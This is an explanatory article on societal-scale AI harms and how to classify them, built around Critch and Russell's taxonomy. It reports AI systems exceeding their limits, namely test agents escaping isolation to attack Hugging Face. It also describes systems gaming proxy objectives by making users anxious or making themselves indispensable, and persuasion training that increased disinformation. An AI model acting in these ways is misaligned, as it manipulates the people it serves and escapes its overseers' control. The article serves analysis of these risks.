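# Large-scale societal harms from AI: unexpected harms, accepted side effects and who is responsible

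## What counts as a societal-scale harm, and how such harms are classified

A societal-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is damage to a society's institutions or shared resources, or damage to individuals that is widespread enough to affect the society as a whole. Examples include a stock market crash set off by trading software, and machine-written falsehoods so numerous that voters cannot tell what happened. Some of these harms are deliberate, but many come from companies, laboratories and public bodies pursuing other goals, which makes it much less clear who is responsible.

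In *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sort such harms into six types. They use a tree of five yes-or-no questions about who built the system, what those people expected it to do to society, and whether they wanted anyone to get hurt.

### Where individual harm ends and societal harm begins

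Critch and Russell started from an initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that recommends technical standards to industry. The draft's chart of possible harms separated harm to individuals from harm to society, and listed harm to whole systems, such as the financial system or the global supply chain, under its own heading. If police arrest a man because of a faulty face match, he suffers an individual harm. If a country's payment network fails for a week, most of the harm goes beyond the combined inconvenience to individual customers.

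Critch and Russell added that harm to individuals also counts as societal-scale once enough individuals suffer it. Their example is lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small to notice, but it builds up and slowly damages mental health. If that happens across a population, the institutions that depend on mentally healthy people can break down too. Critch and Russell do not say how many people are enough. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* (2024) gives a rough sense of scale by referring to chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

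The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines societal harm more narrowly than Critch and Russell do. Her *Beyond the individual* (2021) holds that it cannot be reduced to harm to individuals or groups. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) explains that, in her scheme, harm to a group can be treated as the sum of the harms to its members, whereas damage to the democratic process or the rule of law goes beyond any such sum. On that view, a million similar injuries to a million users would be a collective harm rather than a societal one. Critch and Russell's definition has a vaguer boundary, but it lets an investigator ask who caused mass depression without first deciding whether it counts as damage to society.

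How societal harm is defined affects law and policy. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar complaint about the chart in NIST's draft. They could not tell whether it covered societal effects that involve several interacting systems, and they asked for an extra column for harms to society or the environment. NIST's final *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does recognise that risks can emerge from a system's interactions with other AI systems. It sorts harms into those affecting people, organisations and ecosystems. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *NIST released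 its AI Risk Management Framework*, ecosystems include global financial networks as well as nature.

That official list may shrink. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Critch and Russell include misinformation among their examples of societal-scale harm.

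### The decision tree

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry use a method called fault tree analysis. They start from the event they want to avoid, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and work backwards through the conditions that could cause it. Each condition branches into further ones until the branches end in causes that someone can inspect. If the alternatives at every split are exhaustive, these causes together cover every way the event can happen. Engineers often attach failure rates to the branches to calculate how likely the event is. Critch and Russell's tree starts from a harm to society from AI and has no numbers. It is still guaranteed to be exhaustive because every question in it has a yes-or-no answer.

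The questions concern a system's makers, meaning both its developer (the people or organisation that build it) and its deployer (those who put it into use). One company is often both.

**Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for the technology?** The group can be a company, an army or a social movement. If there is none, the harm is Type 1, which Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility. Many parties' systems produce this type of harm together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs from various companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later intervened and reversed the damage.

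A harm is of Type 2, "bigger than expected", if the AI's makers did not expect it to have a major impact on society. An example would be an open-source program that its makers put online for a few enthusiasts and that turns out to be addictive to millions.

**Did the makers expect the system to pose a substantial risk to society?** If they wanted a large effect and expected it to be good, or at least safe, any resulting harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant with a vast number of users that gradually teaches them to distrust each other.

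Type 4 harms, which Critch and Russell call willful indifference, occur when makers expect a substantial risk and want no one hurt, but go ahead for profit or influence. For example, a company might keep selling a product that it knows is bad for its users' mental health because it sells well. The harm is a side effect, meaning a result that is neither the company's goal nor a means to it. Some side effects are also externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it and that the party responsible does not pay, such as the harm factory smoke does to a neighbour's lungs. In the company's case, the extra burden on public clinics is an externality, while the damage to its own customers is only a side effect.

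**Are the makers primarily state actors?** This question applies only to deliberate harm. If the answer is no, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponization, such as a terrorist group using a drone to carry a bomb. If the answer is yes, it is Type 6, state weaponization, such as an army using autonomous weapons.

The order of the questions affects how a harm is classified. Suppose a man writes a bot to torment one former colleague and never imagines that anyone else will use it, but strangers copy it and harassment spreads through a country's schools. He intended harm, but he expected no major impact on society, so his case falls under Type 2 at the second question, as the well-meaning hobbyist's does. Anyone who uses the tree to assign blame then has to ask about intention separately.

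### One chatbot, six types

An invented example shows how a small change in the facts can move a harm from one type to another. A free chatbot gives financial advice, and within a year half the adults in a mid-sized country use it. One spring it tells most of them to take their savings out of small regional banks. They do so in the same fortnight, and six banks fail. The damage is the same in every row of the table. Each row down to Type 6 changes one fact from the row above, and the last row goes back to the first case.

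| What is true of the makers | Type |
|---|---|
| Three programmers wrote the bot as a hobby and expected a few thousand users. | 2, bigger than expected |
| They expected half the country to use it, and believed that households would be better off and nobody worse. | 3, worse than expected |
| Before the launch a simulation showed them that identical advice to so many people would probably drain small banks. They believed it, and launched because larger banks paid them a commission. | 4, willful indifference |
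| They wanted the small banks to fail, because they had bet on a fall in the banks' share prices. | 5, criminal weaponization |
| They were working for a hostile government's intelligence service. | 6, state weaponization |
| The hobbyists' bot was one of forty similar bots from forty unconnected makers, and no single bot moved enough money to bring down a bank. | 1, diffusion of responsibility |

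The depositors are equally badly off in all of these versions. An investigator who looked only at the failed banks could not tell a Type 3 harm from a Type 4 harm, because the difference is what the programmers believed at launch. The evidence for that is in test reports and old messages. If even one simulation had shown the programmers the risk and they believed it, they knowingly imposed that risk on other people rather than making an honest mistake.

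The table also assumes that the same three people built the bot and ran it. Often different people build and run a system, and then "what did the makers expect?" can have two answers. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) observes that a developer often does not know how others will use its system, and that a deployer may not realize its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind. If a fraud ring had taken the hobbyists' code and altered the advice, the bank failures would be a Type 2 harm for the hobbyists and a Type 5 harm for the ring. Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to go further and split developers into those who build a general model, such as OpenAI with GPT-3, and those who build products on top of it.

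### Deliberate harm by criminals and states

Critch and Russell tell no stories about criminal use because, they say, anyone can imagine it. They point out that software for steering delivery drones could steer explosives, and that a therapy program could be altered to inflict trauma. Companies already have to plan for more ordinary criminal uses. In its December 2025 draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity, NIST warns of deepfake attacks on an organisation's staff, fraud with generated text or images, and autonomous programs that find and exploit weaknesses in software (summarised in Betancourt, 2026, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*).

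The remedies for this kind of harm are partly technical. Suppose a developer wants to release a program that describes photographs, without letting people use it to study or target individuals. Training it only on pictures without people might not help, since it may still describe people well. The developer can instead add a simpler program that checks each picture and rejects any with a person in it, but a hacker could cut that check out of the released code. Critch and Russell therefore suggest scrambling the two programs together so that the combination gives the same answers as before but nobody can separate them. Cryptographers have worked out the theory of this technique, called indistinguishability obfuscation, but when Critch and Russell wrote, the methods were too inefficient for practical use.

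Such locks might also hold back states without strong AI laboratories of their own, but they would do little against states that have them. Critch and Russell grant that wars in which drones fight only drones would be better than present ones, but the same machines are technically close to machines that kill people in large numbers. They tentatively propose AI systems that help governments find terms both sides can accept, and arrangements for rival parties to share control of a powerful system, though they call the idea a long shot.

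Experts do not think that malice accounts for most of the danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were weapons and cyberattacks (a single category), competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and false information. Competitive dynamics can do harm without any competitor intending it, and the last three can arise with or without malice. The specialists judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These are opinions about the future, and the threshold for "catastrophic" is not very high. A financial loss of $100 billion meets it, which is less than a tenth of what the flash crash briefly erased.

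### Why accountability, and why a complete list is not enough

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability, rather than by victim, technology or severity, because they think accountability affects where to look for new risks and which policies might work against them. Their own proposals differ by type. For diffuse harm, they want institutions that can monitor how systems from many companies interact, since no single company may be able to see the pattern. For Type 2, they look to professional standards and to systems that limit their own impact. For Type 3, they propose measuring whether people benefit from a product as well as how much they use it. For Type 4, they propose outside audits and industry norms that a company cannot ignore.

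A 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI by whether it arises on purpose, by mistake or from a system's environment. Critch and Russell point out that this assumes one set of creators with one intention. When several systems with different builders and goals combine to do damage, there may be no such intention. The first question in Critch and Russell's own classification covers these cases, and they describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out.

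*TASRA* acknowledges that completeness alone is worth very little, and that a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. For example, one could divide all harms into those that happen on a prime-numbered day of the month and those that do not, which would cover every harm but teach nobody anything. Critch (2023), in a forum post also titled *TASRA*, hoped that the paper would persuade people that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks, an idea he thought had few supporters outside his own community.

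Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, quote a United Nations advisory board that called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". They built their own classification from a collection of more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. It has nine categories with 69 subdivisions, and they expect to revise it. The board's objection does not really apply to Critch and Russell's tree, which lists the possible answers to five questions rather than particular risks, because those answers will not go out of date.

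The main weakness is the vague wording of the questions. Critch and Russell set no threshold for a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk, so two careful people can agree on every fact about the chatbot and still classify it differently. "Expect" is also hard to apply, because a team may have had a worrying test result in its files and never looked at it.

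## Unforeseen, foreseen and intended consequences

Critch and Russell's tree sorts most harms by what a system's makers foresaw and what they wanted. Social scientists have argued about foresight and intention since 1936, when the American sociologist Robert Merton published a paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. Merton asked why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not predict. He thought organised action, such as a government's, was the best kind to study because organisations usually write down their aims, which researchers can then compare with the outcome.

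### Why makers fail to foresee harm

Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) describes them as cognitive limits. The simplest is ignorance. A company that gave every ten-year-old in a country a chatbot tutor could not know how those children would argue and make friends at twenty, because no generation has grown up that way. Another reason is error, and a common error is to assume that whatever worked last time will work again. A welfare office might buy a fraud detector that did well on ordinary claims and leave it running after a flood, when thousands of honest people file the kind of odd, urgent claim it learned to flag.

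Another reason is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so badly that they give no thought to any other. A team that has to raise the time people spend in an app by Christmas will probably measure time spent and nothing else. Basic values can have the same effect. Programmers who believe that all software should be free might publish a powerful model as a matter of principle without considering who will download it.

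Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever poorer, which encouraged them to form unions and so helped to prevent their impoverishment. Similarly, if an election model gave a candidate a 95% chance of winning, so many of her supporters might stay at home that she lost.

More effort would help with only some of these failures. The tutoring company could run trials for years without getting its answer, whereas the app team could ask a few hundred users how they were sleeping. Both harms are still unforeseen, so both fall under Type 2 or Type 3. Merton's list explains why people fail to foresee consequences, but not who is to blame.

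### Unintended but foreseen

In 2015 the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that his colleagues had stopped distinguishing "unanticipated" consequences from "unintended" ones. Merton had kept to "unanticipated" in 1936, but he used the two words as synonyms in the 1968 edition of his best-known book. De Zwart thinks this was because Merton had begun explaining customs by effects that the participants neither aim at nor notice, as when a rain dance strengthens the bonds of a group, and needed a word about intention to describe them. Other writers copied him. When de Zwart searched Google Scholar, he found about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and about 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

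Treating "unintended" and "unforeseen" as the same thing makes it hard to see outcomes that people expected but did not want. De Zwart calls these "permitted outcomes". A doctor who prescribes a strong drug, for example, expects side effects but does not intend them. De Zwart's political example is China's one-child policy. In 2010 about 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, and researchers often call this an unintended consequence of the policy, which suggests that it surprised the government. But the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had foreseen it. They knew that rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. They told local party workers to teach that girls were worth as much as boys, forbade scholars to study the sex ratio, and kept the policy.

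He suspects that the confusion lasts because it lets researchers reveal something surprising and lets officials avoid explaining why they went ahead. Companies can benefit too. If a social media firm calls its teenage users' poor sleep an unintended consequence, it may be telling the truth about its aims without disclosing what its own researchers had reported before the launch.

De Zwart says that each case needs its own evidence, and he does not claim that officials foresee everything. With his distinction, Critch and Russell's types can be arranged in a table by two questions.

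| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm foreseen** | Type 5, criminal weaponization; Type 6, state weaponization | Type 4, willful indifference |
| **Harm not foreseen** | Empty, according to de Zwart | Type 2, bigger than expected; Type 3, worse than expected |

Types 2 and 3 share a cell because they differ only in how large an effect the makers expected. Type 1 has no cell because the table only works when there is one party whose beliefs and aims an investigator can examine. When forty chatbots interact, for example, their makers may each have expected something different.

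Type 4 covers more cases than its name, "willful indifference", suggests. De Zwart lists several reasons why people go ahead with something they know will do harm. They may be indifferent to the harm, they may be gambling that it will not turn out too badly, or they may believe that doing nothing would be worse. To avoid a year-long queue, for example, a health ministry might introduce an AI triage system that it knows will misjudge some patients. "Accepted side effect" describes that decision more fairly than "willful indifference" because it leaves the reason open.

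De Zwart leaves the remaining cell empty because he argues that nobody can intend what they do not anticipate. This is true if anticipating something means having it in mind, but not if it means thinking it likely. A saboteur who releases a program to black out a city, believing it has a one in a hundred chance of working, intends a blackout without expecting one. Critch and Russell's tree would put him in Type 2, along with the man who wrote the harassment bot. Placing the question about intention before the one about expectation would classify both cases correctly.

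### How likely is "expected"?

Critch and Russell set no threshold for a "substantial" risk, so their question could be read as asking whether the makers thought harm more likely than not. But it may require much less, because people can be quite sure that a risk exists and still think the harm itself improbable.

The stricter reading, which counts a harm as expected only if it is more likely than not, gives bad results when the stakes are high. Suppose a company thinks one of its products has a 60% chance of ruining the sleep of 100,000 people, and another has a 2% chance of stopping the payments of 50 million people for a week. Multiplying probability by the number affected gives an average of 60,000 people for the sleep product and 1 million for the payments product. Under the stricter reading, a collapse of the payment system would count as an honest surprise, although the company had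 estimated the danger and it was by far the larger one. So the probability needed for a harm to count as expected has to fall as the possible harm grows.

The probability threshold cannot fall to zero, though. Anyone who builds a widely used system can imagine some disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and if that were enough, nearly every large product would be a potential Type 4 harm. People have to judge where in between a risk becomes substantial, and they will not all agree.

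Whether a company should have expected a harm also depends on which events the probability covers. If each update to a product has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one failure in 70 updates is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. Even if the company never expected harm from any particular update, it should have expected harm from a year or two of updates. The same applies to users. If a chatbot makes one user in 10,000 seriously ill, each user is almost certainly safe, but about 50,000 out of half a billion will fall ill. For harm on the scale of a society, it makes more sense to ask what the makers expected from their whole course of action, across all users. Otherwise a company could avoid foreseeing any harm by considering only one launch or one customer at a time.

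None of this supplies the missing number, but an investigator can at least record the probability and severity the makers had in mind. Two people who label the harm differently can then see that they agree about the facts.

### When the engineer is worried and the board is not

The tree treats the makers as sharing one expectation, but people in the same company may expect different things. Suppose an engineer has written a memo about a product's likely effect on elections, her manager has filed it, and the directors have never heard of it. If the company's expectation is whatever the directors expected, the harm is Type 3. That rule rewards directors for making sure that bad news does not reach them.

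Counting any employee's worry as foresight would be worse. If 1% of a firm's 3,000 engineers raise a false alarm about any given launch, the firm will collect 30 warnings about a harmless product. After any disaster, somebody could find a memo that predicted it, so any large company would count as willfully indifferent to any harm it caused.

It seems better to ask whether the warning and its evidence reached someone who could delay or change the product. The engineer's memo passes this test if her manager could have stopped the launch. But under this test, a company that keeps its safety staff far from anyone with authority still escapes blame. The test also misses cases in which no one person has all the relevant information. One team may know that a product makes its users suspicious of each other, while another knows that half the country is about to get it. Neither fact is very worrying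 on its own. The company has all the information it needs to foresee the harm, but no one has put it together.

Critch and Russell do not set a rule, but they say that some employees may detect a danger of Type 2 or Type 3 and still find it hard to change anything if the company is making a lot of money, unless there is some chance of exposure or outside intervention. In their fictional illustration of Type 4, employees of a company, X-corp, complain that it does not adequately check whether its automated product testing is good for users, but there is never a convenient time for major changes. Nobody in the story clearly believes that users are being harmed. The employees know only that the company has not checked properly, which is closer to Merton's immediacy of interest than to foresight. A strict reading of the tree would put X-corp under Type 3.

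The example suggests that Critch and Russell want Type 4 to cover companies that prefer not to know about a risk, but the wording of their question excludes those companies. The tree would need a further question about whether the makers had good reason to expect a substantial risk, whatever they believed. It would also need to specify the date at which their expectations are judged, since these can change after release.

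### Criminals who use someone else's model

A general-purpose language model can write a job application or a fake letter from a bank. Suppose its developer doesn't want any customers to commit fraud with it, expects that a small share will, and releases it anyway. One customer then swindles pensioners across the country.

This fraud could be Type 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on whom one counts as the creator and what that party expected. In the tree, Type 5 is for criminals who create AI in order to do harm, and this swindler only typed requests into a finished product. Yet when Critch and Russell discuss Type 5, their examples are tools that somebody else built for a good purpose, such as software for delivery drones. The tree also lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2.

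This is less of a problem if each party gets its own type, as the hobbyists and the fraud ring did, and if the swindler counts as a maker because he put the system to use. The fraud is then Type 5 for the swindler. For the developer, it is Type 4 if the developer thought the risk was substantial and Type 3 if not.

Type 4 groups very different developers together. One company may spend heavily on filters and refuse thousands of suspicious customers but still expect a substantial amount of fraud, while another may do nothing to prevent it. Both belong to Type 4 because they foresaw the abuse and did not want it. Safeguards change the classification only if they work so well that the developer no longer expects a substantial risk, in which case any fraud that gets through moves to Type 3. Judging whether the release was reasonable requires comparing what each company did with what it could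 have done, and the tree does not include that comparison.

### What other classifications lose

Yampolskiy's 2015 classification is hard to apply to the three programmers in the earlier example, who knew that their financial chatbot would probably drain small banks and launched it for a commission. They did not set out to break the banks, but they can hardly claim to have made a mistake. According to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the scheme also separates dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. It also includes AI that becomes dangerous independently, for example by improving itself, which Critch and Russell's tree does not single out.

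Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a different division in a 2019 article for Lawfare. They observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, which draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a machine failed or a person abused it. They added a third category, structure, which covers the ways a technology changes the pressures and incentives that people act under. For instance, AI that is good at finding hidden missiles could make nuclear-armed states more nervous of each other, even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it.

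The chatbot worked as its makers expected and no customer abused it, so the bank failures would have to be classified under structure. That would direct an investigator to the larger banks' commission, which is useful to know about for preventing the next case, but away from the fact that three identifiable people knew what was likely to happen. Newer schemes have the same gap. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's 2025 framework, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), has four headings: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. None of them is for harm that the makers foresaw and accepted.

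For the much larger MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications, including Critch and Russell's. They coded as many as they could by who or what causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and when it arises. They started from Yampolskiy's scheme and revised it until the risks fitted. Of the risks they coded, 35% are intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% "other". These figures are from the repository's fourth version, released in December 2025, which was the latest the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed in August 2026.

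The definitions matter more than the percentages. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. Their coding rule therefore contains the confusion that de Zwart complained of. The programmers expected the banks to fail, so by this definition the failures are intentional, in the same category as a terrorist attack. The failures don't fit under "Other" either, because that category is for risks whose intent is unclear or could go either way, and the programmers' intent is clear. Slattery and colleagues put none of Critch and Russell's risks there.

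As a result, the published figures do not show how much of the 35% is intended harm and how much is harm that someone foresaw and accepted. The coders also followed each source's wording and avoided guessing at intent, so they could not have separated the two where the source had not. This matters little when people use the repository for its main purpose, which is to look up risks and compare lists. It matters more if a government reads the figure as the share of risks that come from criminals and hostile states, and spends its money accordingly. The problem would be solved by using two columns, one for whether anyone expected the harm and one for whether anyone intended it.

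In the repository, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to decisions or actions by AI systems and 38% to those of people. The questions in Critch and Russell's tree are only about people. A model that learns to deceive its users and a model that gives them wrong answers because of poor data would therefore both be Type 3 if their makers expected neither, although engineers would fix them in very different ways. Critch and Russell could fairly reply that they set out to classify accountability and that they discuss technical causes separately. Slattery and colleagues also admit that dividing causes into human and AI is too simple, because many risks come from the two interacting.

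They also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would put the same new risk in the same category. Critch and Russell report no such test of their tree. Researchers could easily run one by giving twenty people the same file on the bank failures, including one memo expressing concern, and counting how many choose Type 3 and how many choose Type 4.

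## Harm that is bigger or worse than the makers expected

Bigger-than-expected harms (Type 2) happen when a system's makers misjudge how large its effect on society will be. For example, a product can become harmful because more people use it, even if its software doesn't change. Worse-than-expected harms (Type 3) happen when the makers misjudge whether a large effect will be good. A product that learns from its users can become more harmful in this way without gaining any more of them.

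### Harmless for one person, harmful for a million

In Critch and Russell's story of the Indulging Advice Bot, a chatbot helps people talk through the stress in their lives. During a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so the makers release a free downloadable version that runs offline. More than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress, such as a job or a college course. Most people who heard this on their own would think about quitting and then forget it. But users' friends have had the same advice and are thinking about quitting too, so whole groups leave together, unemployment rises and public education suffers.

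The bot gave the same advice during the trial, but the makers had recruited individuals rather than groups of friends, so hardly any tester knew anyone else who was using it. A trial with ten times as many strangers would have given the same reassuring result. To find the problem, the makers would have had to give the bot to whole friend groups, or to a whole town, and compare them with similar groups without it.

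Critch and Russell think AI systems need *scope sensitivity*, which means behaving differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies are running and where. If a bot sends one person to Central Park for her lunch break, she has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each send someone there at once, the park is overcrowded. A scope-sensitive bot might spread its suggestions over many parks and several hours. Each copy needs a rough count of the others, so the copies have to communicate a little, perhaps through human overseers. This is feasible for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and can count its users, but it would not have helped with the advice bot, which people download and use offline.

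Critch and Russell also suggest barring a system from influencing certain features of society. The makers of the advice bot could have made employment one of these. The bot would then have to predict its effect on employment and avoid advice that changed it noticeably, or an outside body could measure the effect and send the bot a warning signal. When they wrote in 2023, researchers had hardly tried such methods in the real world and had not applied them to language systems.

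### One mistake made a million times

The advice bot's suggestions were reasonable for each person who received them. Scale also matters when a system is simply wrong.

Suppose a million people have to work out whether a tax rule applies to them, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. On average, 10,000 will make a mistake. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically differs from that average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. A tax office can hire enough staff to deal with that. Now suppose everyone asks the same model, which has a 1% chance of getting the rule wrong and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still 10,000 mistakes, but there is a 99% chance that nobody makes a mistake and a 1% chance that all million people do.

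Few real systems are this uniform, because people phrase their questions differently, ignore advice or use competing products. But even a weak correlation between their mistakes makes the total number of mistakes vary much more. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of the total is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of people and p is each person's chance of error. With ρ = 0.01, which is too small to notice among a few acquaintances, the standard deviation rises from about 100 to about 9,950. The tax office then has to be ready for 30,000 mistakes in a bad year.

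The model is right 99% of the time in all of these cases, so a company cannot tell which case it is in from average accuracy alone. One advantage of shared errors is that whoever runs the model can correct it for everyone at once. The advice bot is also troublesome because its makers can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

### ChatGPT's unexpected popularity

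OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the people who built it told MIT Technology Review a few months later that its popularity had surprised them. By April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using it each week.

ChatGPT is a good example of the mistaken expectation behind a Type 2 harm. Its use is clearly society-wide, but popularity is not a harm, and whether any damage is also society-wide has to be judged separately for each suspected effect. OpenAI could honestly say in 2022 that it had not expected a mass product, but by 2025 it could no longer use that excuse for any change to ChatGPT.

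A company can be surprised by how people use its product. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Counting users would not have revealed this change in how they used the product.

A system can also have effects outside the laboratory before anyone releases it. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a social media company generates hate speech to test a filter, the collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse its insults. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so this effect was unplanned, but an attack on one company is not in itself a societal-scale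 harm.

### When a system pursues the wrong measure

Type 3 harms often involve a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that makers train a system to increase in place of the value they care about. In Critch and Russell's story of the Cynical Email Helper, a company with over a billion users wants to make email easier. It cannot readily measure ease, so it counts how often people send the replies its software suggests. The software also privately explains each suggestion. It might advise someone not to tell Julia that he has plans with Kevin before her party, because she could be jealous. Users send more of the suggested replies when the explanations make them nervous, so the software learns to make them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious, secretive and easy to offend.

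Nobody at the company designed this behaviour. The makers wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, since people can use a product often without benefiting from it. In a related story, governments negotiate treaties through software that learns to increase its own use. It settles each small dispute to the officials' satisfaction, but the agreements become so complicated that no government can manage without it. Critch and Russell compare this to racketeering, in which someone creates a problem and then sells the solution.

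A trial can fail to detect the danger, as a simple calculation shows. Let x be how hard a company pushes its proxy, and let V be the product's value to society. Suppose that V = 20 + 4x − 2x², where 4x is the benefit from greater engagement and 2x² is the harm from lost trust.

| Push (x) | Benefit of engagement (4x) | Cost in trust (2x²) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
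| 1 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 14 |

Value peaks at x = 1, returns to its starting level of 20 at x = 2, and falls to 14 at x = 3. In a trial at x = 0.5, value rises by 1.5. If the company assumes that six times the push will bring six times the gain, it will expect a value of 29 at x = 3. The actual value is less than half that, even though the company's engagement figures are the highest it has ever had.

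Measuring trust as well as engagement would help, but perhaps not in a small trial. At x = 0.1, the benefit is 0.4 and the cost is 0.02, which is small enough that the company could easily mistake it for random variation. The formula is invented, and some products will have no such peak. The pattern appears whenever the cost grows faster than the benefit. This might happen with the email helper, because each person who becomes suspicious gives others a reason to be suspicious too.

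### What happens to the values that a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to do damage. Their model describes the world by L attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The designers give a machine a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the machine increases the proxy for as long as it can.

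In one hypothetical example, a website recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. Its designers can measure revenue easily, but engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is harder still. They have the machine maximise revenue and engagement quality. At first the total rises, reaching 20 when there are 5 units of everything. But the machine continues until there are about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of diversity or well-being, and the total falls to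 14.1.

The total stops there because, in this formula, pushing well-being below zero uses up attention instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which neglect keeps paying off. It has two important conditions:

- For any level of value u, the states of the world that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the machine changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
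- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, optimising any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes will eventually reduce value to u or below, however low u is. This holds for every optimisation method, so a better algorithm does not prevent it.

The compactness condition is necessary too. Suppose a society values only two goods and can always exchange one unit of either for one of the other. A machine that maximises one good can then reduce the other without limit while their sum stays the same. The theorem requires trade-offs that get worse as the machine optimises further. It also doesn't specify how long the damage takes, and a real company can change its objective before the damage is done.

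Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies can work. If the machine leaves the attributes that the proxy omits exactly as they were, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided that the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Both remedies are hard to apply to the email helper, because nobody had a list of everything it should leave alone and its makers took years to notice the effect.

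Adding the missing attributes might not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a machine whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which that objective can still be catastrophic.

### Training models to win people over

Researchers have looked for this effect in language models, mostly with simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two messages about a real product, election candidate or news story. Another model, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and the first model was trained on the winning message. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages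 about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the version that included predicting comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
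| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

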